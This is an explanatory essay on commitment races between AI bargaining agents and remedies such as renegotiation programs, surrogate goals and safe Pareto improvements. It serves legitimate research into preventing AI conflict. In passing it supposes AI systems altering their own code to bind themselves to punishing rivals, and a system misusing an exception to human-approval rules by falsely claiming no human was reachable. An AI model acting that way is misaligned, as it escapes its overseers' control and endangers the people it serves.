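Whether an agent moves first depends on what it has learned by the time it chooses, not on when it chooses. If an agent works out on Monday that its rival will bind itself on Friday, and takes this as given, it is already moving second.

An agent may prefer not to learn about its rival, because an agent known to read its rival's code first will lose to any rival willing to commit without reading. Suppose each purchasing agent can either read the other's code before deciding or commit without reading it. If only one reads, it finds a real commitment and swerves, so it gets −1 and the other gets +1. If both read first, neither finds a commitment, so both swerve and each gets 0. If both commit without reading, each gets −10. These are the payoffs in the standard table, with reading first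 in place of swerving.

Kokotajlo gives an example in which both agents only want to defend themselves. Two AI systems think for a while about game theory and then alter themselves to heavily punish anyone who bullies them. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other any demand above the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. When they meet many years later, they are locked into all-out war.

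The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions are both reasonable definitions of a fair deal. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have hoped for. Suppose two firms share 100 processors, but the second has only enough work for 50. The Nash solution gives them 50 each. The most the firms could hope for is 100 and 50, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each two-thirds of its maximum, or about 67 and 33. If the first firm has bound itself to accept no less than 67 and the second no less than 50, their demands add up to 117 processors, and each firm thinks the other is demanding more than its fair share.

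### Would intelligent agents really race?

Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents may fail to foresee the disaster and choose better commitments, because the pressure to commit comes before they have had time to become wise. He compares their situation to the centipede game, in which two players take turns either grabbing most of a growing pot or leaving it to grow. Both would gain by leaving it alone for a long time, but each wants to grab it just before the other does, so by backward induction the first player grabs it at once.

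Another objection is that people rarely threaten each other or fight costly battles, so AI systems may not either. Kokotajlo answers that an AI system could make a devastating commitment just by altering its code, and that other agents could check that commitment more easily. Some systems may also be harder to retaliate against, or have less reason to worry about their reputations. He adds that people do make brutal threats, especially where there is no government to stop them.

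In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlass and Miettinen (2025) let people make credible commitments before an ultimatum game and found that they exploited this power less than theory predicts. So an inability to commit can't be the only reason people hold back. This is weak evidence about AI systems, though, because an agent built to maximise its owner's payoff may not hold back.

Kokotajlo also considers the objection that any system foolish enough to rush into commitments would fall for other bad arguments for acting in haste, and so would be too incompetent to hurt anyone. He hopes this is true but wouldn't count on it. He also says he isn't certain that commitment races are a big problem.

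The informal post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (April 2025; ASI is artificial superintelligence) argues that agents have no need to hurry. An agent has to commit before it reads the other side's commitment, but it can put off reading for as long as it likes. Two agents could each think carefully, commit to something close to an obvious fair split, and only then read each other's commitments.

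The two sides' commitments might still overlap a little, so the post adds a rule to limit the damage. Suppose two agents are dividing a pie and each has committed to 51%. Each takes 50%, then destroys whatever the other has above 49%, plus another 0.5% of the pie for every 1% by which its own share falls short of 51%. This extra punishment reduces the other agent's share and so triggers more punishment, until the shares settle at 47% each. Without the extra punishment, an agent could commit to 70%, hoping to meet one that asks for only 30%, and lose nothing if it was wrong.

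The same rule is much harsher when the overlap is bigger. If both commit to 60%, each ends up with 20%, and if both commit to two-thirds, nothing is left. The rule also works only in disputes where a small overlap can do just a little damage. If the cloud provider sells the whole block to somebody else whenever two claims clash, an overlap of one processor does as much damage as an overlap of fifty.

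The post's author soon lost confidence in the argument. In a note dated 13 April, the author put the chance that it works at 75%, because an agent might imagine its rival accurately enough to be influenced by it without meaning to. Three days later, the author reported finding a potentially fatal flaw and said that commitment races might remain a serious problem after all.

The flaw concerns what the post calls a "rock with an ultimatum", an agent that has made itself as impossible to negotiate with as a rock. Suppose our agent plans never to yield to rocks, but then considers yielding to those that became rocks without knowing about this exception. The exception would prevent some crashes, and it can't encourage anyone to become a rock, because it doesn't apply to anyone who knew about it. So our agent should adopt it. But if other agents reason the same way, becoming a rock early, without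 knowing about the exception, is a winning strategy again, and agents are back to racing to commit first.

A commenter argued that refusing a rock's offer punishes the earlier decision to become a rock. The author came to think this might be a better argument than the post's own, but became less sure that races end fairly. The author still thought the pie rule might stop a small overlap from turning into a disaster.

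### Delay in verification

Agents that are in no hurry can still crash if checking a commitment takes time. Suppose two AI systems are negotiating over a resource, and each can bind a successor to demand 60% of it. The first does so. Before the second has finished verifying its rival's commitments, it binds its own successor to demand 60% as well. Neither would have done this if it had already seen the other's commitment, but the two successors now demand 120% between them.

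Checking a commitment takes far longer than announcing one, so the more carefully agents guard against bluffs, the longer they take to learn of each other's real commitments.

Our agent's commitment crosses with the rival's if the rival committed too recently for our agent to have finished checking, or if the rival commits before it has finished checking ours. If checking takes five minutes, the dangerous period lasts ten minutes, five before our agent commits and five after. If the rival has a 1% chance of committing in each minute, the chance that the two commitments cross is 9.6%, just under the 10% limit for committing on the standard table. If checking takes ten minutes, the chance is 18%, and the agent should stay flexible.

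This assumes that the rival might commit at any time. If the provider opens bidding at eleven and both agents want to be first, both will commit at eleven, and even a one-second delay is long enough for a crash.

### Programs that fail to recognise each other

Conditional commitments are supposed to avoid this by responding to the other side's code. But suppose both firms submit the text-comparing program, which swerves only if the other program is identical, and one firm's programmer adds the comment "Approved by the purchasing team" at the top. The computer ignores the comment when it runs the program, but the two files no longer match. Both programs therefore go straight and each firm gets −10, although both firms wanted to swerve.

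A firm might not discover the problem in advance, because its program swerves every time it plays a copy of itself. If there is a chance m that the two files differ, submitting this program has an average payoff of −10m. A firm that expects its rival to use the program could instead submit one that always swerves, and get −1. The text-comparing program is therefore better only if m is below 1/10.

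Even recognising the other program isn't always enough, since agent B crashes into an exact copy of itself.

### Wrong beliefs about the other program

Two programs can also miscoordinate when both work exactly as intended. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, show this with a small example called the Scheduling Game. Two people each have an AI assistant that negotiates the time of a meeting. The meeting takes place only if both assistants choose the same slot:

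| What the assistants choose | First person's payoff | Second person's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Both choose slot 1** | 3 | 1 |
| **Both choose slot 2** | 1 | 3 |
| **Both choose slot 3** | 1 | 1 |
| **Different slots** | 0 | 0 |

The first person prefers slot 1 and the second prefers slot 2, but both would rather meet at any time than not meet. The assistants are programs that can read each other's code.

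Suppose the first person thinks that the second will probably submit an accommodating program, which chooses slot 1 if the other program's code is "always slot 1" and slot 2 otherwise. This would be a reasonable choice, because the program gets slot 2 from anyone willing to give way and still avoids a clash with anyone who isn't.

Let b be the first person's estimate of the chance that the second submits the accommodating program, and assume the alternative is "always slot 2". Submitting "always slot 1" is then worth 3b, because the accommodating program responds with slot 1 and the alternative doesn't. Submitting "always slot 2" is worth 1 in either case. The first person's own version of the accommodating program would do worse, because two accommodating programs would each choose their own favourite slot and never meet. So the first person should submit "always slot 1" if b is more than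 1/3.

The second person can reason in the same way and submit "always slot 2". The meeting doesn't take place, and both get 0, although each submitted the best program given what they believed. DiGiovanni and colleagues call this a subjective equilibrium, which is like a Nash equilibrium except that the players' beliefs may be wrong. Being able to read code didn't help, because the two people had to choose their programs before seeing each other's, and neither of the programs they chose uses what it reads. (DiGiovanni and colleagues propose renegotiation between the programs as a remedy.)

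A worse crash makes this mistake less tempting but doesn't rule it out. In Chicken, a firm facing the same two kinds of rival would again submit "always go straight" only if it were more than about 82% sure that its rival's program would give way. If two firms are each 90% sure, both will submit it and crash.

### A single crash and a lasting deadlock

In a crash, both firms lose a known amount once, when the provider sells the block to somebody else at midnight. In a lasting deadlock, their losses grow for as long as both sides refuse to withdraw. If the provider instead left the block idle until one agent withdrew, and each firm lost 1 unit per idle hour, then after ten hours each would have lost as much as in a crash in the standard table. If neither agent could ever withdraw, each firm would have lost 168 units after a week.

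Commitments don't always last, though. In *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014), commitments lapse at random, and a negotiator whose commitment has lapsed can make a new one. The result is a war of attrition. Suppose each purchasing agent's commitment has a 5% chance of lapsing every hour, and the first agent to become free gives way. The deadlock then lasts about ten hours on average, so it is about as bad as a crash. If the chance is 1% an hour, the deadlock lasts about fifty hours.

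A designer deciding whether to commit needs to count this whole loss. If the expected loss is 50 instead of 10, committing is worthwhile only when the chance that the other side is already bound is below 2%, rather than 10%. The longer a commitment takes to wear off, the more certain the designer needs to be that the other side isn't already bound.

Deadlocks also differ in whether the two sides can keep bargaining. In Dutta's 2023 model, both sides make new demands in the next round after a clash. In equilibrium, they can delay agreement only for a limited time, and when they do, they may start with extreme demands and soften them over time. The two AI systems in Kokotajlo's example can't revise their demands, because each has bound itself to punish the other's idea of a fair demand.

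### Warning signs

An assessor can look for a commitment race in an agent's logs. The clearest sign is that the agent could have read its rival's code before committing and chose not to. Another is that it commits a little earlier in each new standoff. Neither proves there is a problem, since committing early is reasonable if the rival has no way to bind itself. The assessor can therefore run the same standoff twice, once against a rival that can commit and once against a rival that can't. An agent that hurries only when the rival can commit is probably racing.

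The logs should also record when each side committed and when the other side finished checking. If the gap between commitments is often shorter than the time it takes to check one, the agents have been relying on luck, even if they haven't crashed yet. Tests with instant verification would not reveal this problem, so the assessor should add a realistic delay.

To find programs that fail to recognise each other, the assessor can change a harmless detail, such as a comment or a variable name, and see whether the agent still swerves against the altered copy. The assessor should also test the agent against programs that other firms wrote for the same purpose. Disagreements about fairness that stay hidden in equal disputes show up in lopsided ones. Suppose the assessor asks two agents how to divide 100 processors when one firm can use only 50. If their claims add up to more than 100, the agents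 may deadlock.

Wrong beliefs are harder to see in an agent's behaviour, because an overconfident agent looks just like a well-informed one until it crashes. The assessor can ask each side beforehand how likely it is to win. Only one side can win a standoff, so if the two answers add up to more than 100%, at least one side is too confident. If only one agent is available, the assessor can compare its predictions with what its rivals did over many standoffs. An agent that expects rivals to yield 90% of the time will value going straight at −0.1 and prefer it to yielding, which is worth −1. If rivals actually yield 70% of the time, going straight is worth −2.3, and the agent would do better to yield.

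## Preventing the crash or reducing its cost

Each side loses 10 in a crash and nobody benefits, so two agents should be able to agree in advance on a way to avoid one. But an agreement about who wins won't appeal to an agent that already expects to win. A designer can instead change only what happens when both sides refuse to yield, which is easier to agree on but harder to build.

### A shared signal

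Suppose the cloud provider tosses a coin just before midnight and shows both purchasing agents the result. On heads, our agent holds on and the rival withdraws. On tails, they do the reverse. Each agent's payoff averages 0, and they never crash.

Nobody has to enforce this, because either result leads to one of the game's two pure equilibria, where neither agent gains by switching alone. The game theorist Robert Aumann introduced the general idea, called correlated equilibrium, in 1974. Each player receives a signal, and no player gains by ignoring its own signal while the others follow theirs.

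The provider could also send each agent a private instruction, and sometimes tell both to withdraw. An agent told to withdraw will obey if there is at least a one in ten chance that the other is holding on, so the provider can have both withdraw up to 9 times in 11. In some versions of Chicken, private signals give both players a higher average payoff than a coin toss does. They can't on the standard table, because the two payoffs never add up to more than 0.

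Both agents have to see the same result of the coin toss, trust that nobody rigged it, and still be free to act on it. If the provider tossed the coin at eleven, the loser would have an hour to bind itself to hold on, and the winner would then have to withdraw. The provider should therefore toss the coin at the last moment, or both agents should bind themselves beforehand to obey the result.

The agents may also refuse to use the coin. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) point out in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* that two players who each expect to win won't think a coin toss is an improvement. On the standard table, an agent that is 95% sure its rival will yield expects 0.45 from going straight, more than the 0 it expects from the toss. Any agent that is more than 10/11 (about 91%) sure will refuse the toss. A less confident agent may claim to be that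 sure in the hope of a better deal.

### A waiting period

Two agents that have committed without seeing each other's commitments could still avoid a crash if the commitments took a while to become binding. The proposed Boomerang protocol would give each agent one chance to withdraw its commitment during that delay, as if a driver who threw out the steering wheel could catch it when it came back.

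The agents commit on a shared system, such as a blockchain, that records when each commitment arrives. Each commitment becomes binding only after a fixed waiting period. Before its own deadline, each agent files a sealed final decision to keep or cancel its commitment. Only the agent that committed later may make its decision depend on the other's.

Suppose the waiting period is thirty minutes. Our agent commits to holding on at 11:01, and the rival does the same at 11:02, before seeing our agent's commitment. Without a waiting period, both would get −10. With the waiting period, our agent files "keep" and the rival files "cancel if the other side keeps". The system then opens both decisions and cancels the rival's commitment, so our agent gets +1 and the rival gets −1.

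The rival has good reason to file this decision. If our agent keeps its commitment, the rival gets −1 instead of −10, and if our agent cancels, the rival gets +1 either way. Our agent should keep its commitment unless it thinks the chance that the rival will hold on regardless is above 2/11, the same critical risk as before.

The protocol seals the decisions because agents would otherwise race to announce them. An agent could still tell its rival privately what it had filed, so the protocol lets anyone who learns a decision early cancel the commitment. The waiting period must also be long enough for the later agent to check the earlier commitment. If checking takes five minutes, a five-minute waiting period is just enough, because the earlier commitment is already visible when the later agent commits.

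But the protocol starts a new race, because whichever agent commits first will probably win. The loser of this race loses only 1 instead of 10, but the race favors agents with fast connections and encourages them to commit before they have thought about the terms. Another rule therefore lets the earlier agent make its decision depend on a later offer, if both agree. Suppose a driver who swerves will hit a hedge and lose 20, while the winner gains 10. The driver who committed later can offer a deal in which both cars stop and he publicly admits defeat and pays the other driver 1. The winner then gets 11, and the loser loses 1 instead of 20.

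Getting everyone to use the protocol is probably the hardest part. An agent can ignore it if it can bind itself elsewhere without a waiting period. An agent might also refuse to back down after committing second, accepting a crash now to build a reputation for ruthlessness. Or it could publicly hand its decision to a trusted third party with a record of never changing its instructions, which would make the decision credible without revealing the sealed file.

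### Renegotiation programs

A program can keep its original strategy and add a clause for avoiding the crash. DiGiovanni and colleagues call this a renegotiation program. It contains a default program, which is whatever the owner would otherwise have submitted, and a rule that proposes an improvement whenever the defaults would produce a wasteful result:

```
if the other program also renegotiates:
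    work out what our two default programs would do
    if we both propose the same improvement on that:
        play my part in the improvement
    otherwise:
        do what my default program would do
otherwise:
    run my default program against the other program
```

If both firms' defaults always go straight, and both programs propose that two agents about to crash should withdraw instead, then both firms withdraw and each gets 0. If one default goes straight and the other swerves, there is nothing to renegotiate, because any outcome better for one firm would be worse for the other.

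An agent that expects to win has no reason to object to replacing the crash's payoff of −10 with 0. If there is a 95% chance that the rival's default yields, the agent would have refused the coin toss, but this change raises its expected payoff from 0.45 to 0.95.

The fallback can also reflect the two sides' strength. Two countries that would have fought over a territory could instead hold a lottery for it, in which each side's chance of winning equals its chance of winning the war. Or they could simulate the war and honour the result.

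### Why players would renegotiate, and what they must believe

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a player never expects to do worse by turning its program into a renegotiation program. If the rival doesn't renegotiate, the player's default program runs as before. If both renegotiate but their proposals differ, the default programs again decide the outcome. If the proposals match, both players do at least as well as they would have otherwise. The proof assumes that an indifferent player will choose to renegotiate.

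The proof also requires players to be certain that nobody will punish renegotiation. A rival that doesn't renegotiate with our program must treat it exactly as it would treat the default alone. If the rival instead swerved against a program that always goes straight, but went straight against the same program with a renegotiation clause, adding the clause would change our payoff from +1 to −10. DiGiovanni and colleagues consider such a rival implausible, because the clause makes no difference to how our program treats it.

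The programs must also recognise each other. The part that renegotiates has to follow a template that both programs can check, but each firm can choose any default, so an extra comment in the default does no harm. Each program also has to compute what the two defaults would do together, which is hard if either default is a large neural network.

### A guaranteed floor

The bigger difficulty is that the two proposals have to match. If each program proposes that the other side withdraw, they still crash. Researchers call this the selection problem, and it looks a lot like the original game of Chicken.

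DiGiovanni and colleagues solve part of the problem by having each program announce a set of acceptable outcomes. If the sets overlap, a rule known to both programs picks an outcome from the overlap, chosen so that no other outcome there is better for both. The firms have to agree on the rule but don't need to bargain over it, since either firm could get the same results under a different rule by changing its set.

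They then ask what a player can safely add to its set. An outcome is efficient if no other outcome is better for one side without being worse for the other. On the standard table, every outcome or lottery without a crash is efficient, and the worst a player can get from one is −1. So when a crash is coming, our program can add every outcome that gives the rival exactly −1 and us at least −1. The rival's program can add the mirror image. The only outcome that both programs add gives each side −1, and this guaranteed floor is 9 units better than the crash.

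Our firm loses nothing by this, because the rival gets no more than it would have got by giving way completely, so it has no new reason to hold out. If our program also offered 0 each, a rival that would otherwise have accepted −1 might insist on 0. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that the guarantee can't be higher in general, since there are always beliefs that would leave both players at the floor.

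Reaching −1 each is awkward on the standard table because no single cell has these payoffs. The agents could get −1 each on average by using a lottery in which they both withdraw nine times in ten and crash one time in ten. They would use this lottery, rather than both simply withdrawing, only if they had failed to agree on anything better.

Each program's set also has to depend on the other program. If ours always offered −1 each, the rule might pick that outcome against a rival that would have accepted a better one for us. Even so, DiGiovanni acknowledges in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* that the published algorithm needs repair. The algorithm offers the floor to any program that renegotiates in this way, so a rival risks little by demanding more. He thinks the offer could depend on the rival not bargaining harder, but still wants to confirm that the mathematics works.

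### Improvements that don't depend on who would have won

Renegotiation is one kind of safe Pareto improvement. A Pareto improvement is a change that helps somebody and hurts nobody. A change to how agents bargain is a "safe" Pareto improvement if it leaves every side at least as well off, whatever their original strategies and however the game would have turned out.

*Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) shows how to recognise such an improvement without predicting who will win. It compares three versions of Chicken. The first has an extra action that is worse than one of the alternatives whatever the other player does. The second removes that action. The third renames the actions in the second version, doubles each player's payoffs and then adds 4.

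The argument rests on two assumptions. The first is that players never choose an action that is always worse than another, so they will play the first two games alike. The second is that players treat two games alike if they differ only in the names of the actions and the scale of the payoffs, so they will also play the last two alike. Therefore, if Alice would have won the first game, she would also win the third, and if the players would have crashed in the first, they would also crash in the third. In each case both get more in the third game, so they should choose it, even if nobody has any idea which result to expect.

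### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal is something an agent comes to care about so that others will threaten it instead of what the agent originally cared about. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, Tobias Baumann named it in a 2017 blog post, and Eliezer Yudkowsky thought of something similar independently. (The Center is a research organisation in London that tries to prevent conflict between powerful AI systems.)

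Suppose a rival threatens to outbid our firm for every block of processors next week unless our agent withdraws tonight. Carrying out this threat would leave both firms at −10. Before the rival makes any threat, our firm opens a commercially worthless account and designs its agent to mind losing that account as much as losing next week's processors. The rival can now threaten the account instead. Suppose carrying out this second threat would leave the rival at −9.9 rather than −10.

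If our agent gives in nine times in ten to either threat, the results against a rival that threatens regardless are:

| | Our firm's average | Rival's average |
|---|---|---|
| **Threat to next week's processors** | −1.9 | −0.1 |
| **Threat to the worthless account** | −0.9 | −0.09 |

The rival prefers to threaten the account because our agent gives in just as often, and the rival loses a little less if our agent refuses. Our firm is better off because a refusal no longer harms its real business, so we count that outcome as 0 for the firm.

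The agent must give in to both threats equally readily. If it cared less about the account, the rival would go back to threatening the processors, and if it gave in more often, it would attract more threats. The agent can do this without changing what it values, by adopting a policy of responding to both threats in the same way, which DiGiovanni calls concession equivalence. If the rival isn't sure that the policy is genuine, our firm can compensate it for the risk by accepting threats that are much cheaper for the rival to carry out.

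For this to work, the rival has to believe that our agent will treat a worthless account as precious, and only an inspection of the agent could really show that. Oesterheld argues that an agent should adopt its surrogate goal before deciding on other commitments.

### Promises that others can check afterwards

Sometimes neither side can see how the other makes decisions, for instance because a government will make the decision. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) study improvements that need only promises about visible behaviour. A court or an outside observer can check afterwards whether each side kept its promises.

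One such arrangement is a token game. The players write their choices on pieces of paper and reveal them at the same time. These choices matter only because the players have promised to take particular real actions depending on what the papers show.

In their example, two countries claim a sea route that melting ice has opened. Each can assert its claim with its navy or with a diplomatic announcement. If only one sends its navy, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both make announcements, they share control and get 2 each. If both send their navies, they go to war and get −10 each. The countries could also claim parts of each other's territory. Neither would normally do this, but if both did, one could get 8 while the other got −1.

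These extra actions make better outcomes possible. Every payoff in the token game is 0.6 times the original plus 2, so winning still brings 5, losing brings 2 instead of 0 and joint control brings 3.2 instead of 2. The countries give the winner 5 and the loser 2 on average by using a lottery between (8, −1) and (−1, 8) that favours the winner by two to one. The paper lists the payoff for war in the token game as −5.5, but the stated formula makes it −4, which the countries can reach by tossing a coin between joint control and war.

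The token game keeps some risk of war by design. If the countries promised never to fight, both would be tempted to choose the navy every time, and the token game would no longer be a rescaled version of the original.

The standard table leaves no room for this. A rescaling that leaves neither side worse off can't change the payoffs when one driver wins, because +1 and −1 already add up to the highest possible total. And if a formula that multiplies by one number and adds another leaves both +1 and −1 unchanged, it leaves every number unchanged, including the crash payoff of −10.

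If both sides can credibly reveal what they would have done by default, they can promise to replace the crash with something better and leave the other outcomes unchanged, much as renegotiation programs do. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that this works whenever some possible outcome is worse for both sides than it needs to be. A default is easiest to reveal when it depends on something public, such as the recommendation of a forthcoming report.

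They also worked out how hard it is for a computer to find each kind of improvement. "Fast" here means that the time needed doesn't explode as the game gets bigger, while no known fast method exists for the problems marked "hard":

| Promise | Improvement on the standard table | Finding one in general |
|---|---|---|
| **Give up certain actions** | None | Hard (NP-complete) |
| **Play a token game with lotteries** | None | Fast |
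| **Play a token game without lotteries** | None | Fast for a fixed number of players |
| **One side changes what it does, depending on its default** | None | Hard (NP-hard) |
| **All sides do so together** | Replace the crash | Fast |

Even checking whether one promise to give up actions is a safe improvement is as hard as deciding whether two networks have the same structure, and nobody knows a fast way to do that.

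### Payments and outside insurers

Sauerberg and Oesterheld later added payments to token games. Their "Chicken with Concede" gives one player an extra action that it would never normally choose, because it helps the other player at its own expense. We can adapt this to the standard table. Suppose the rival could give up a long-term reservation as well as tonight's block, leaving our firm at +3 and the rival at −2. The two payoffs add up to +1, which is more than any cell of the standard table, and payments can divide the extra value:

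| Choices on paper | Original payoffs | New payoffs | What the firms do |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both swerve** | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | Rival concedes, we pay 2.5 |
| **Only we go straight** | +1, −1 | +1, 0 | Rival concedes, we pay 2 |
| **Only the rival goes straight** | −1, +1 | 0, +1 | Rival concedes, we pay 3 |
| **Both go straight** | −10, −10 | −4.5, −4.5 | Crash with probability 45%, otherwise both swerve |

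Every new payoff is half the old one plus 0.5, so neither firm has a reason to choose differently, and neither can end up worse off.

Without the extra action, neither payments between the firms nor a promise to destroy some of one's own winnings helps on the standard table, although such a promise sometimes helps in other games. Sauerberg and Oesterheld propose that the players instead sell an outsider a contract whose value depends on the token game. They show that this makes an improvement possible in nearly every game where the players' payoffs don't always add up to the same total.

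For example, the two firms could promise that if both papers show "straight", they will both withdraw in reality and each pay an insurer 10. If the chance of that outcome is 1%, the promise is worth 0.2 to the insurer, who pays each firm 0.1 in advance. Every payoff in the standard table then rises by 0.1, and the real crash never happens. This works only if money can replace the losses from a crash and the insurer can estimate the risk reasonably well. The insurer would also pay less for the contract because the firms might secretly agree never to choose "straight" together.

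In experiments on randomly generated games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that their additions, especially payments, made improvements substantially larger and more common.

### Three objections

Oesterheld himself found a gap in the argument for surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements. As DiGiovanni explains it, the argument shows that both sides do better than they would by default, but not that they do better than under every alternative. Suppose a firm would by default send its agent to play ordinary Chicken. A safe Pareto improvement would leave the firm better off than that, but the firm might do better still by sending a program that always goes straight. The argument therefore needs to explain why the firm should compare the improvement only with the default.

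One reply is to look for changes that improve on any program the firm might choose, so that no default has special status. Renegotiation programs attempt this, since the firm can use one that contains the program that always goes straight. The other reply is Oesterheld's point about adopting surrogate goals before making any other commitments.

A second objection is that agents will demand more if conflict harms them less. Suppose the payoffs are those in the standard table, except that both firms know their programs will fall back to −1 each instead of crashing. If the rival goes straight with probability p, going straight is now worth 1 − 2p and swerving is worth −p. Going straight is therefore better unless the rival is certain to go straight, in which case the two are equal. Both firms choose defaults that always go straight, and both get −1 every time. They would have averaged −0.1 in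 the mixed equilibrium of the ordinary game, so the fallback has made them worse off.

The floor still improves the outcome for any given pair of programs. The harm arises because firms that know about the floor choose more aggressive programs. They could be even worse off against a rival that doesn't renegotiate, because nothing would then reduce the damage when their aggressive defaults crash.

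DiGiovanni discusses two conditions an agent might set before agreeing to take part. Participation independence means that the other side demands the same amount whether or not the agent takes part. Foreknowledge independence means that the other side demands what it would have demanded if it had known in advance that the agent wouldn't take part. A rival that demands 60% of the processors from everybody would meet the first condition. It could still fail the second, if it would have demanded only 50% had it not expected the agent's participation to make a clash less harmful.

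Our agent can check participation independence by reading the rival's code. Foreknowledge independence depends on why the owner chose that code, which our agent may not be able to tell from the code itself. DiGiovanni says the argument for requiring foreknowledge independence is less clear, and whether agents need it is an open question.

The third objection is that earlier commitments may rule these remedies out. A program that always goes straight and has no renegotiation clause can't add one later if its owner has given up the power to change it. Well-meant safety rules could also block these remedies. DiGiovanni imagines developers who forbid their AI system to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems had killed everyone, nobody could approve a surrogate goal. He suggests an exception for surrogate goals when no human can be reached. This exception would need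 careful checking, since a system could misuse it by claiming that nobody was available.

Advanced agents may also find these remedies without help. DiGiovanni thinks they probably will, but isn't confident enough to say that developers can ignore the risk of closing off the remedies first.

### What researchers have tested in current models

The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda, published in April 2026, includes testing whether current language models endorse commitments that would unwisely rule out safe Pareto improvements. The Center also wants to find models that fail to suggest such an improvement when it is clearly advisable, misunderstand what one is, make plain mistakes in reasoning about it, or commit without looking into the alternatives when they have time to. It plans to begin with conversations and move on to negotiations between agents that delegate to subagents.

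The work is at an early stage. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) mentions a brief report on the first tests and a benchmark still being built, but gives no failure rates. It says a staff shortage is holding back progress. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning*, describes a workflow for the tests, the next steps, and a rough account of what counts as unambiguously bad behaviour.

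The agenda's only general assessment of current models is anecdotal. DiGiovanni reports that they are mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even when given plenty of background material, though they help with some tasks. He expects clear failures in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and he isn't sure how much tests of current models will reveal about future ones. So we don't yet have an estimate of how often any model would make such a commitment, or evidence that giving models better information would stop them.

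An assessor can still try a simple version on a particular agent by offering it two equally firm commitments, only one of which has a renegotiation clause, and giving it time to ask questions. An agent that picks the commitment without the clause should be able to explain why. A good reason might be that this rival punishes renegotiation. Looking tougher is a poor reason, because the clause changes nothing unless the rival has one too.

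### Which remedy suits which crash

A designer who knows how a crash is likely to come about can choose among the remedies as follows:

| How the crash comes about | What may prevent it or reduce its cost | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Both sides commit at the same moment** | A coin toss that both have agreed to obey, or a waiting period | An agent that expects to win refuses the toss, or commits outside the system |
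| **Both hurry to commit before they know enough** | A waiting period, or a renegotiation clause in every commitment | Agents race to publish first, or commit too early to include the clause |
| **Checking a commitment takes too long** | A waiting period at least as long as the check | The later agent holds on anyway |
| **Programs fail to recognise each other** | A shared template for renegotiation, with any default inside it | The firms use different templates |
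| **Each side wrongly expects the other to yield** | Renegotiation, or a token game with an outside insurer | Cheaper conflict leads both to choose more aggressive defaults |
| **The sides disagree about what is fair** | Renegotiation with sets of acceptable outcomes | They may get no more than the floor of −1 each |
| **An agent refuses a threat and the other side carries it out** | A surrogate goal | The other side doubts the goal, or bound itself before the agent adopted it |
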